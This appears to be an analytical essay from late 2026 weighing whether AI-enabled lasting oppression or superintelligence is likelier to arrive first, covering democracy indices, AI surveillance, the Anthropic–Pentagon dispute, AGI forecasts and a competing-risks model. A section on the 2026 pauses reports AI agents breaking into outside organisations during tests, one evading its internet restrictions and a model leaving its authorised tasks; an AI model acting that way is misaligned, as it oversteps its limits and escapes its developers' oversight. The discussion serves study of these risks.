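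Autocracies also depend on loyalty, which Veitch argues AI can only simulate. But a ruler needs obedience and may not care whether an obedient robot feels anything. Simulated loyalty that never failed would be more useful to him than a general's sincere loyalty, which can change. A stronger objection is that nobody yet knows how to make sure highly autonomous AI will obey. Veitch thinks such systems will be impossible to align, while Finnveden and colleagues think a sufficiently patient institution could probably align them. If Veitch is right, permanent rule by a human dictator may be impossible, but AI takeover becomes more likely.

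Veitch's final reason is economic. Many autocracies justify themselves by delivering growth, so they have to join the race to develop AI, which ties them more closely to booms and busts in the world economy. AI also makes workers redundant, and they may turn against the regime. This seems right for a period in which AI can replace office workers but not soldiers. A government would then have millions of angry citizens while still depending on human troops, who might have unemployed relatives among the protesters. Generous state payments, as in Hadshar's American scenario, might calm the citizens.

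This danger would largely pass once robots replaced soldiers and police as well, so AI might make autocracies less stable for some years before making them more stable. Veitch makes a legal and political argument without data on how long regimes survive, so it can't establish how large the effect would be or how long it would last. But it is a reason to doubt that each improvement in AI will make oppression more secure.

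### Lasting until AGI arrives

If permanent oppression needs AI that can replace soldiers, officials and workers, it probably has to wait for AGI. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausible that AI substantially below human level in some areas would be enough, or perhaps even the right combination of other technologies. But before AGI, a ruler would still depend on many people who could stop cooperating. AI that made them less likely to defect would lengthen his rule without making it permanent.

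An oppressive order that began before AGI could still become permanent afterwards. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution doesn't need all the necessary technology at the start. It could first become stable enough to last a few decades, then use that time to make itself last for centuries. Rulers who start with cameras, informers and human police could replace them with AGI when it arrives.

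Oppressive regimes might not need AI to last until AGI arrives. Suppose an ordinary autocracy has a 3% chance of ending each year. It would then have a 74% chance of lasting another 10 years and a 30% chance of lasting another 40. If AGI is 10 years away, most such regimes would still be in power when it arrives, whether or not AI surveillance works. If AGI is 40 years away, whether surveillance helps them survive matters much more.

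Surviving until AGI helps a regime only if it can get AGI and control it. A small dictatorship might have to rent its AI from an American or Chinese company, which could withdraw the service or secretly make the AI loyal to the company instead. The Chinese government could use systems built at home, and so could an American government that had escaped the control of voters and courts. Either might then become almost impossible to overthrow from inside, while remaining vulnerable to the other.

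A permanent global order would have to remove that vulnerability too. Finnveden and colleagues argue that human-level AI may be enough for an institution to keep dominance over the whole world. But unless the major powers agreed to unite, gaining that dominance would probably take far better AI than the institution's rivals had. By the time it had such AI, it might already have a superintelligence or be close to building one.

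## How near each outcome is in late 2026

Most people already live under autocracies that could still be in power when AGI arrives and might then use it to stay in power permanently. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. They wrote the report for V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg institute that rates political systems worldwide. By their count, 74% of people, about 6 billion, lived in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005.

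They also found that 44 countries were becoming more autocratic, up from 12 in 2005, while only 18 were becoming more democratic. The 44 hold 41% of the world's population. They include Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, so not all of them have autocratic governments yet.

These figures mainly measure national oppression. The 92 autocracies are separate states, and some are hostile to one another. Even if every country became an autocracy, they would not form a global order unless one government or alliance could command the rest.

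An autocracy by V-Dem's definition also isn't always an oppressive order. About 46% of humanity lives in electoral autocracies, which hold elections on terms that heavily favour the government. Voters there sometimes remove the government anyway. In 2018, Malaysians voted out a coalition that had governed since independence. Another 28% of humanity lives in closed autocracies such as China, where voters can't remove the government.

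### The United States on the democracy indices

For more than 50 years, the United States met V-Dem's standard for a liberal democracy, which has effective checks on the government as well as free elections. In 2025 it dropped to an electoral democracy. Nord and colleagues estimate that its level of democracy has fallen back to its 1965 level. Congress's ability to constrain the president fell the most, losing a third of its score in a year and reaching its lowest level in over a century. The scores for elections barely changed.

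Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) is less severe. It gives the United States 81 points out of 100, down from 84, and still rates it Free. That is the country's lowest score since the 100-point scale began in 2002, according to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index*, and the same as South Africa's.

According to both assessments, Americans could still vote their government out, so an oppressive order had not arisen in this leading power. But Congress and the courts would have to stop a president who tried to change that, and V-Dem thinks Congress has become much less able to do so.

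### How the indices work, and how far to trust them

V-Dem has more than 4,200 scholars and other experts rate features of a country's politics, such as media censorship and the independence of its courts, and combines their ratings into a Liberal Democracy Index from 0 to 1. Freedom House's analysts award up to 40 points for political rights and up to 60 for civil liberties. The United States got 32 and 49.

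Both therefore depend on judgement, and experts may have become harsher or more pessimistic. Andrew Little and Anne Meng tested this in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) using measures that require less judgement, such as how often governments lose elections. They found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. Defenders of the expert ratings reply that modern rulers often weaken democracy in ways these measures miss, for example by getting friends to buy the newspapers. This seems right about some countries, but it also makes the ratings harder to check.

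The number of democracies is uncertain too. Nord and colleagues put 21 countries so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that the true number of democracies could be from 74 to 95.

The population figures also depend heavily on India, which has nearly 18% of the world's people. V-Dem classifies it as an electoral autocracy. If it counted as a democracy, the share of people living in autocracies would fall from 74% to about 56%. Freedom House staff write in HeraldNet's *It's a free country* (2026) that the share of people in Free countries fell from 46% in 2005 to 21%. India accounts for most of that fall, because Freedom House downgraded it to Partly Free in 2021. Of the 87 countries that were Free in 2005, 76 have stayed Free since, according to Democracy Without Borders.

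Neither index measures how much AI contributes. Of V-Dem's 44 autocratising governments, 32 use media censorship, the most common tactic and one that long predates AI. The indices roughly indicate how many rulers might want better tools of control, but not how many have them.

### AI surveillance in the United States

Some of the best-documented growth in American AI surveillance is in immigration enforcement. The American Immigration Council counted 58 new uses of AI for immigration at the Department of Homeland Security between July 2025 and January 2026, according to World Journal's *ICE利用AI追蹤移民 白卡、糧食券恐成線索*, a Chinese-language account of a forum at New York University. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) added 28 of them, and half of the new systems use generative AI.

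ICE uses ELITE, an app built by the data company Palantir, which maps possible targets along with their personal details and helps ICE decide which areas to go to first. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that new recruits could use the app before they had passed background checks. The government never published the privacy assessment that the law requires.

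In September 2026, ICE also set up a five-year agreement to buy up to $125 million of data and analysis. In its planning documents, ICE asked for vehicle location histories, advertising data, social media activity and communications records, as well as models that predict and find patterns, according to Biometric Update's *ICE commits more than $21M to Thomson Reuters intelligence and surveillance services*. By the end of November, ICE had placed orders worth about $27.7 million.

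A contract doesn't establish that a product works. The journalist Katya Schwenk told the New York forum about Edge Ops, a company that won a no-bid contract of about $12 million to build a system for tracking immigrants. Some of the pictures of executives on its website turned out to be stock photographs.

ICE also doesn't seem to expect AI to replace its analysts. On November 19 it published a notice about hiring as many as 1,500 analysts through contractors. Some would run AI agents that search records and link them to people, and others would resolve conflicting identities and look for false matches. Biometric Update's *ICE considers 1,500 contractor analysts for biometric intelligence and agentic AI* notes that this is only market research, and that government officials would still make the final decisions. But an agency that could trust software to do this work would have little reason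 to look for 1,500 people. Language models may let an agency read everything at little expense, but people still have to work out whom the records describe.

The most important question for an oppressive order is whether the government extends its use of these tools from immigrants to its opponents. There are some signs of this, but the evidence is weaker. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) describes court records from a Maine case about people who observe ICE's operations. The records indicate that ICE's files on a person can be used to screen travellers at the border. In another case, three trade unions allege that the government searches non-citizens' social media for disfavoured opinions, such as support for Palestinians. A court has let the case proceed but hasn't found that the allegation is true.

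Voter records bear even more directly on elections, the means of removing a government. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter that relays other outlets' reporting, says that Homeland Security collected voter records from at least 47 states. On October 9 a federal judge blocked the Justice Department from running state voter rolls through a citizenship database, and the department said it would appeal. The department had also sued 30 states for their unredacted rolls and lost before all 26 judges who had issued final rulings, eight of them Trump appointees. If these second-hand figures are right, American courts were still a serious obstacle to this kind of surveillance in the autumn of 2026.

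### AI surveillance in China

China already has an oppressive order, and new AI tools matter there mainly because they could make that order harder to remove. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked set of about 133,000 texts meant to help a language model find politically sensitive posts. The texts included complaints about rural poverty and about police who extort money from business owners. In *The party's AI* (December 2025), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute described China's use of AI in censorship, policing, courts and prisons, and work on models that can monitor opinion in minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan.

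Along with the accounts that OpenAI banned, this is good evidence that Chinese organisations are building language models into surveillance. The evidence doesn't show how well the models work or how many police stations use them. Outsiders know more about American systems because lawsuits, procurement notices and journalists expose them. China has much less of this exposure, so its shorter public record doesn't mean it has less surveillance.

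### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the autumn of 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction on the department's use of its Claude models and allow them "for all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both bans were only terms of use. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see what the department did with Claude.

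On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, called these threats contradictory because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated Claude as essential to national security.

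Amodei had different reasons for the two limits. He objected to mass surveillance on principle, because agencies can legally buy data and use AI to assemble it into a picture of anyone's life. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current AI isn't reliable enough, and he accepted that they might one day be critical for national defence.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, DW reported. But his denial doesn't settle much, because the two sides disagreed about what the law already allows. A department that buys location data on millions of people and has AI analyse it might not consider this mass surveillance.

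On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, with different results.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on August 27. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the statute he used. The judge noted that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a security risk, and that the government was still discussing work with it on Mythos.

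On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government under a different statute. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority read this statute as not requiring hostile intent. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. The dissenting judge thought the statute requires malice.

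Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its own supply chain, but the California court's injunction still blocks the broader measures, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. It was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

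The government has a reasonable case. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that an army can't depend on a supplier who reserves control over lawful military uses. Many people who oppose mass surveillance would also be uneasy about a company deciding what an elected government may do. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that the Pentagon was planning mass surveillance.

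The dispute with Anthropic is better evidence that a company's refusal gives little protection. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The government also showed that it could punish a company that refuses, which may discourage the next one from refusing. This makes leading-power oppression somewhat easier than it would be if every AI company held to the same limits. But if Amodei is right that current AI can't be trusted with fully autonomous weapons, an American government would still need soldiers.

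### When forecasters expect AGI

Forecasts for AGI range from the late 2020s to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey asked about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, was 2047.

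With an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, and an even chance that it arrives by 2050 if it does, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. But the institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expect AGI much sooner, but the site's definitions of AGI are less demanding. In July 2026 their forecast for "weakly general AI" was August 2028. To qualify, a single system must pass a set of tests, including a conversation test, a maths exam and an old video game. Their forecast for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. That system must pass harder tests, including assembling a model car with a robot. Even a system that passed all of these tests could be unable to do many people's jobs.

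The same forecasters can give different answers when a question is worded differently. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. On aggregate, they gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The survey is too old to show current opinion, but the gap of almost 70 years is a reason not to rely heavily on any single date.

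People inside the AI companies tend to forecast a narrower milestone, AI that can do AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was about a 60% chance that an AI would build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Clark and OpenAI know things that outsiders don't, but Anthropic and OpenAI also benefit when investors believe such dates.

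| Forecaster | What they forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus (July 2026) | One system that passes a modest set of tests | August 2028 |
| Jack Clark (May 2026) | AI that builds its successor without people | About 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | One system that passes harder tests, including a robotics test | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters (spring 2026) | AI better than strong professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
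| Expert panel (spring 2026) | The same | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

### From AGI to superintelligence

None of the forecasts in the table is for superintelligence. Estimating its date means adding the time from AGI to superintelligence, and forecasters disagree about that at least as much as they do about the date of AGI.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives only about a year after AI begins to outperform the best programmers. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have revised their dates since publishing it, but they still expect automated research to drive the transition. At the other extreme, Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, said in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" even to human-level intelligence. If he's right, both AGI and superintelligence will require a different kind of AI.

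The length of the transition depends mostly on whether AI research becomes a self-reinforcing loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next improvement. Suppose AI's research ability doubles in 12 months. If each further doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the next three take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. If that pattern continued indefinitely, any number of doublings would fit into five years. But good ideas also get harder to find. If that makes each doubling take 20% longer than the last, progress slows even if AI does all the research.

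Any work that AI can't speed up limits the loop too. Suppose a research project used to take 100 days, and AI now does 80% of the work ten times as fast as people did, while the other 20% takes as long as before. The project would take 28 days, so research would go about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would take 20 days.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

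The strongest independent evidence that it could is how quickly AI is learning to do longer tasks. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

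At that rate, the length of task that AI can complete half the time would grow from 16 hours to a working month, about 167 hours, in a little over a year. This is a large extrapolation, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. A laboratory would also need AI to succeed much more than half the time before leaving it unsupervised.

The companies report rapid change in their own work. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures, and the 26% figure relies on ratings made by Anthropic's own models. In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research that would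 take a skilled person a few days. Humans still had to intervene in more than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

Independent tests are less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions from two unpublished papers and compared the results with the human researchers' work. The agents handled all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, but they suggest that AI is better at running experiments than at judging which are worth running.

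More code also doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads. They studied software in general, but AI companies may have the same problem.

If the loop were already strong, AI progress should be accelerating. Progress is fast, but it isn't clearly accelerating. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of AI capability. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch finds since September 2024.

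This doesn't rule out a loop. AI's help may already be keeping progress from slowing as research gets harder. AI-led research also only became common at Anthropic during 2026, and models that benefited from it may not be out yet. There is fairly good evidence that AI now saves researchers a lot of labour, but much weaker evidence that this has started to shorten the time to superintelligence.

### The pauses of 2026

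In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work because their systems had got out of control. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

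OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside testing of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These stoppages were too short to affect forecasts that disagree by decades very much, but a later one could matter more. On September 20, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. Reuters relayed a *Wall Street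 Journal* report that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests.

The incidents suggest that AI can already evade some of its developers' controls, which is a reason to take an early AI takeover more seriously. They are weaker evidence about how near superintelligence is, because a system can be good at breaking into computers and still be poor at choosing research questions.

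A longer pause would probably need rivals or governments to join. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei called for companies and countries to coordinate on the speed of AI development, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman agreed in principle. The only firm commitment either company made was to let outside evaluators work inside it. On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits, but it is voluntary, and Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI.

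## Calculating which outcome is likelier to come first

Anyone who can roughly guess how likely each outcome is in a given year can calculate which is likelier to come first. The answer depends much more on some guesses than on others, and it's easy to combine the guesses wrongly.

### Two events competing to happen first

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for something to happen, such as a patient's death or a machine's failure. When any of several events could happen first, statisticians call them competing risks. For example, a cancer patient might die of a heart attack before the cancer kills her, so a doctor who wants to predict how many patients will die of cancer also has to know how healthy their hearts are.

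Oppression and superintelligence compete in much the same way. But a patient dies only once, while a country could get superintelligence first and an oppressive order later, possibly as a result. The model gives the chance that oppression comes first, not the chance that it ever comes.

In the simplest version, the hazard rate of each outcome stays the same for as long as neither has happened. Then

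chance that oppression comes first within *T* years = *d* / (*d* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*d* + *s*) × *T*)).

Here *d* is the hazard rate for oppression and *s* is the hazard rate for superintelligence. Both are written as decimals, so 2% a year is 0.02. *T* is the number of years considered, and e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

The formula multiplies two chances. The chance that neither outcome happens within *T* years is e^(−(*d* + *s*) × *T*), so 1 minus that is the chance that at least one does. The fraction *d* / (*d* + *s*) is the chance that oppression comes first. Putting *s* on top instead of *d* gives the chance that superintelligence comes first.

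The meaning of *d* depends on the scope of oppression. For the United States, it could be the yearly chance that an oppressive order arises. For China, which already has one, it would have to be the yearly chance that AI makes that order practically impossible to remove. The examples below use illustrative inputs, not forecasts for any country.

Suppose *d* is 2%, *s* is 10% and *T* is 25 years. There is a 95% chance that at least one outcome happens in that time and, if so, a 2 in 12 chance that oppression comes first. Overall, there is a 16% chance that oppression comes first, a 79% chance that superintelligence does, and a 5% chance that neither happens in that time.

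If *s* is only 3%, the chance that oppression comes first rises to 29% even though *d* hasn't changed, because rulers have more years to seize control before superintelligence arrives.

| Hazard rate for superintelligence | Oppression first | Superintelligence first | Neither within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 29% | 43% | 29% |
| 10% | 16% | 79% | 5% |
| 30% | 6% | 94% | Less than 1% |

*The hazard rate for oppression is 2% in every row. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.*

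Superintelligence has an even chance of arriving within about 7 years if its hazard rate is a constant 10% a year, and within about 23 years if the rate is 3%. Forecasts of AGI differ by at least that much, so two people could agree about politics and still disagree about whether oppression is likely to come first. If superintelligence were impossible, the chance of oppression within 25 years would be 39%.

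### How long the interval lasts

A constant *d* is unrealistic if lasting control needs AI that doesn't exist yet, because the danger then lasts only from the arrival of that AI until superintelligence. If this interval lasts *L* years, the chance that oppression comes first is 1 − e^(−*d* × *L*).

Suppose *d* is zero until AI can support lasting control and 10% a year after that. The chance that oppression comes first is then 18% if superintelligence follows 2 years later and 63% if it follows 10 years later. The tools of control arrive before superintelligence in both cases, so the length of the interval matters as much as which technology comes first. Even if Reistad is right that the tools require less capable AI than superintelligence, the interval could be short.

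The hazard rate during the interval matters as much as the interval's length, because the formula multiplies the two. A rate of 2% for 10 years gives the same 18% as 10% for 2 years. Someone who thinks AI will make a takeover very tempting but expects superintelligence soon afterwards could reach the same answer as someone who expects a long interval in which few people try.

The time it takes to build an oppressive order also reduces the chance that it comes first. If building it takes 3 years, a 2-year interval is too short, and the chance falls from 18% to zero. A 10-year interval leaves 7 years in which the order could be completed, and the chance falls from 63% to 50%.

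### Averaging over fast and slow worlds

Nobody knows the right values of *d* and *s*, and entering the average of several guesses can give a badly wrong answer.

Suppose our world is equally likely to be fast or slow. In the fast world, AI research soon speeds itself up, so *s* is 30% and *d* is 2%. In the slow world, *s* is 2% and *d* is 4%. Over 25 years, the chance that oppression comes first is 6% in the fast world and 52% in the slow one. Because the two worlds are equally likely, the overall chance is the average, 29%.

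If we average the hazard rates first, we get 3% for *d* and 16% for *s*. Putting those into the formula gives only a 16% chance that oppression comes first.

Averaging the rates at the start is wrong because it describes a third world, in which superintelligence has a 16% chance of arriving each year throughout the 25 years, and we don't think we live in that world. If we live in the fast world, superintelligence will probably arrive within a few years, and its high hazard rate won't matter after that. If 10 years pass without either outcome, the probability that we live in the slow world rises from 50% to 93%, and our estimate of *s* should fall to about 4%. Averaging at the start keeps *s* at 16% despite this evidence, so it leaves out most of the long, slow futures in which oppression has time to come first.

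The correct method is to calculate the chance that oppression comes first in each world, then average those chances, weighted by how likely each world is. Someone who is 80% confident in the fast world should put the overall chance at 15%, while someone who is 80% confident in the slow world should put it at 43%.

### Published estimates of lasting oppression

To calculate an answer, we need an actual value for *d*. Several people have published estimates of quantities that are easy to mistake for *d*.

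The best-known estimate is Caplan's, who on Econlib gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more. Spread evenly over the first 1,000 years, that is a hazard rate of about 0.005% a year. If all 5% fell within the next century, which seems more natural for someone who thinks AI is the main danger, the rate would be about 0.05% a year.

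Caplan also made conditional estimates, which Stephen Clare reports in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024). Caplan's estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. His 5% therefore depends heavily on how likely he thinks a single world government is. He gave no such figures for AI, but he did for cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality, which would lower his estimate to 3% if people kept their reproductive freedom and raise it to 10% under extensive government regulation.

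Clare's own estimate is for roughly the next century, and he multiplies three guesses:

- a 25% chance that technology, particularly AI, makes it possible for a ruler to entrench himself permanently
- a 25% chance that a leader or group then tries
- a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed

The result is about 0.3%. Clare is very unsure of these numbers and encourages readers to try their own. The second guess looks low if it covers rulers of single countries, since few autocrats want to lose power. Raising it to 90% gives an overall risk of about 1.1%. But Clare's third guess requires a decisive advantage over rivals, so his estimate fits global oppression better than national oppression.

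Small changes to guesses like these can greatly change the result. *David Althaus's shortform* described Clare's estimate as about 1 in 30,000, whereas the article now puts it at about 1 in 330. Cutting each of the three guesses to roughly a fifth would produce a gap of that size. Althaus thought the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling a non-trivial part of humanity's future was considerably higher, though he hadn't thought about it much. He may disagree with Clare's argument that most other countries would have strong reasons to resist such a regime. Another 80,000 Hours article, *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at "much less than 1%".

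Ord gave no separate number for dystopia. Michael Aird explains in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that Ord included it among "other anthropogenic risks", along with nanotechnology, aliens, microbes brought back from other planets and radical scientific experiments. Ord gave the whole group a 1 in 50 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within 100 years, and said that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

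Even the 1 in 50 may leave out some AI-enabled oppression. Ord gave "unaligned artificial intelligence" a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and Aird couldn't tell whether that category includes AI that faithfully obeys a power-hungry ruler. Ord's estimates also exclude any oppression that humanity could fully recover from. He calls this a dark age, in a passage quoted in an older version of the 80,000 Hours profile.

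### Surveys of experts

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about authoritarian control more directly. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 73% of 1,345 respondents said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. The same share said this about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and 86% said it about false information, including deepfakes.

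This measures concern and doesn't mean that the researchers gave authoritarian control a 73% chance. They might have been concerned because they thought it likely, disastrous, or both. Some may also have had Xinjiang in mind, where it had already happened.

The group's next survey, taken in December 2024 and published in September 2026, did ask for a probability. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). But the question combined extinction with disempowerment, and someone worried only about AI takeover could have given the same answer as someone worried only about dictators. Only about 10% of invited researchers took part, and people at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented.

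The highest estimate with a date comes from MIT FutureTech, a research group that asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) lists power centralisation among the five risks they expected to cause the most severe harm. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, the experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current trends continue. That implies a hazard rate of about 4% a year.

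However, the study's definition of a catastrophe is much broader than lasting oppression. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. If a few AI companies used their market power to overcharge customers by $100 billion, that could count, even if every election remained free. Damage to democracy doesn't have to be permanent to count. The experts thought the risk would stay above 10% even with cost-effective measures to reduce it. This suggests they took the risk seriously, but not that they expected an oppressive order by 2030.

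Forecasting tournaments that cover only extinction have the opposite problem. IDM mentions one run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction this century was about 3%. People living under a permanent dictatorship aren't extinct, so we can't estimate *d* from this figure.

One researcher gave a much higher figure in an online discussion, putting the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, or extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy, at around 40%. He put the chance of scheming AI taking over directly at about 10%, after allowing for safety measures. This is good evidence that some people who have thought about both dangers worry more about the gradual one. But he gave no date, so the 40% can't be converted into a yearly rate. The 40% also seems to include outcomes in which AI systems, rather than a human ruler,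 end up in control.

### Why the estimates can't be pooled

| Estimate | What it measures | Figure | Rate per year, if constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan, on Econlib | A world totalitarian government that emerges within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 | 5% | 0.005% |
| Clare | Totalitarian rule that entrenches itself indefinitely, over about a century | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| Ord, as Aird reports | Existential catastrophe from dystopia and four other kinds of risk within 100 years | 2% | 0.02% |
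| AI researchers, as Portfolio reports | Extinction or similarly severe loss of human power because of AI | 10% (median) | No period given |
| MIT FutureTech's experts, as NDTV Profit reports | Catastrophic harm of several kinds from concentrated power by 2030 | 18% | 4% |
| One researcher, informally | Gradual disempowerment, or extreme concentration of power and loss of democracy | About 40% | No period given |

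The highest yearly rate in the table is more than 1,000 times the lowest. If *s* is 10% and *T* is 25 years, Clare's rate gives a 0.03% chance that oppression comes first, while the MIT experts' rate gives 28%. These rates are for different outcomes, so the gap doesn't imply a huge disagreement, and it would be a mistake to settle on a figure in the middle. Clare could accept that concentrated power will probably do $100 billion of damage by 2030 and still think permanent totalitarianism very unlikely.

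Putting these numbers into the formula would be a mistake even if they all had the same scope, because *d* is the chance that oppression happens while superintelligence doesn't yet exist. Clare's 0.3% also covers a state that uses superintelligence to dominate the world. Superintelligence would come first in that case, so that part of the estimate doesn't belong in *d*. Caplan's and Ord's estimates don't separate the two orders of events either.

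The estimates aren't independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Aird, who compiled a database of such estimates, warns that many of the people in it had probably seen one another's numbers or discussed the subject at length. He also found it hard to tell what some of them were estimating. In the MIT study, experts saw how their peers had reasoned so that they could revise their answers. That can correct mistakes, but it also makes the 272 answers weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones would be.

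Better methods would help, but probably not enough. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* calls the quantification of existential risk speculative, and points to conservation biology and intelligence analysis as fields that have improved their use of expert judgement. But intelligence analysts can check many of their forecasts within a few years, while nobody can check within a lifetime whether a regime lasted 1,000 years.

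### Where the model breaks down

Some of the model's assumptions are easy to relax. For example, a ruler might speed up AI research or ban it, which would change *s*. The model also leaves out how bad each outcome would be. Three other problems affect the result more directly.

An oppressive order may arise gradually, whereas the formula treats it as a single event. Suppose a government first escapes the control of courts and the legislature, and then makes itself impossible to vote out. If each stage has a hazard rate of 4% and superintelligence never arrives, the whole process takes 50 years on average, the same as a single event with a hazard rate of 2%. But if *s* is 10%, the chance that oppression comes first within 25 years is only 7% with two stages, compared with 16% for the single event, because superintelligence often arrives after the first stage but before the second is complete.

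If a country has already completed the first stage, the chance that oppression comes first there rises from 7% to 28%. Someone who thinks the recent decline in American democracy has put the United States well into the first stage should therefore think this outcome is much more likely than someone who thinks the decline is temporary, even if they agree about everything else.

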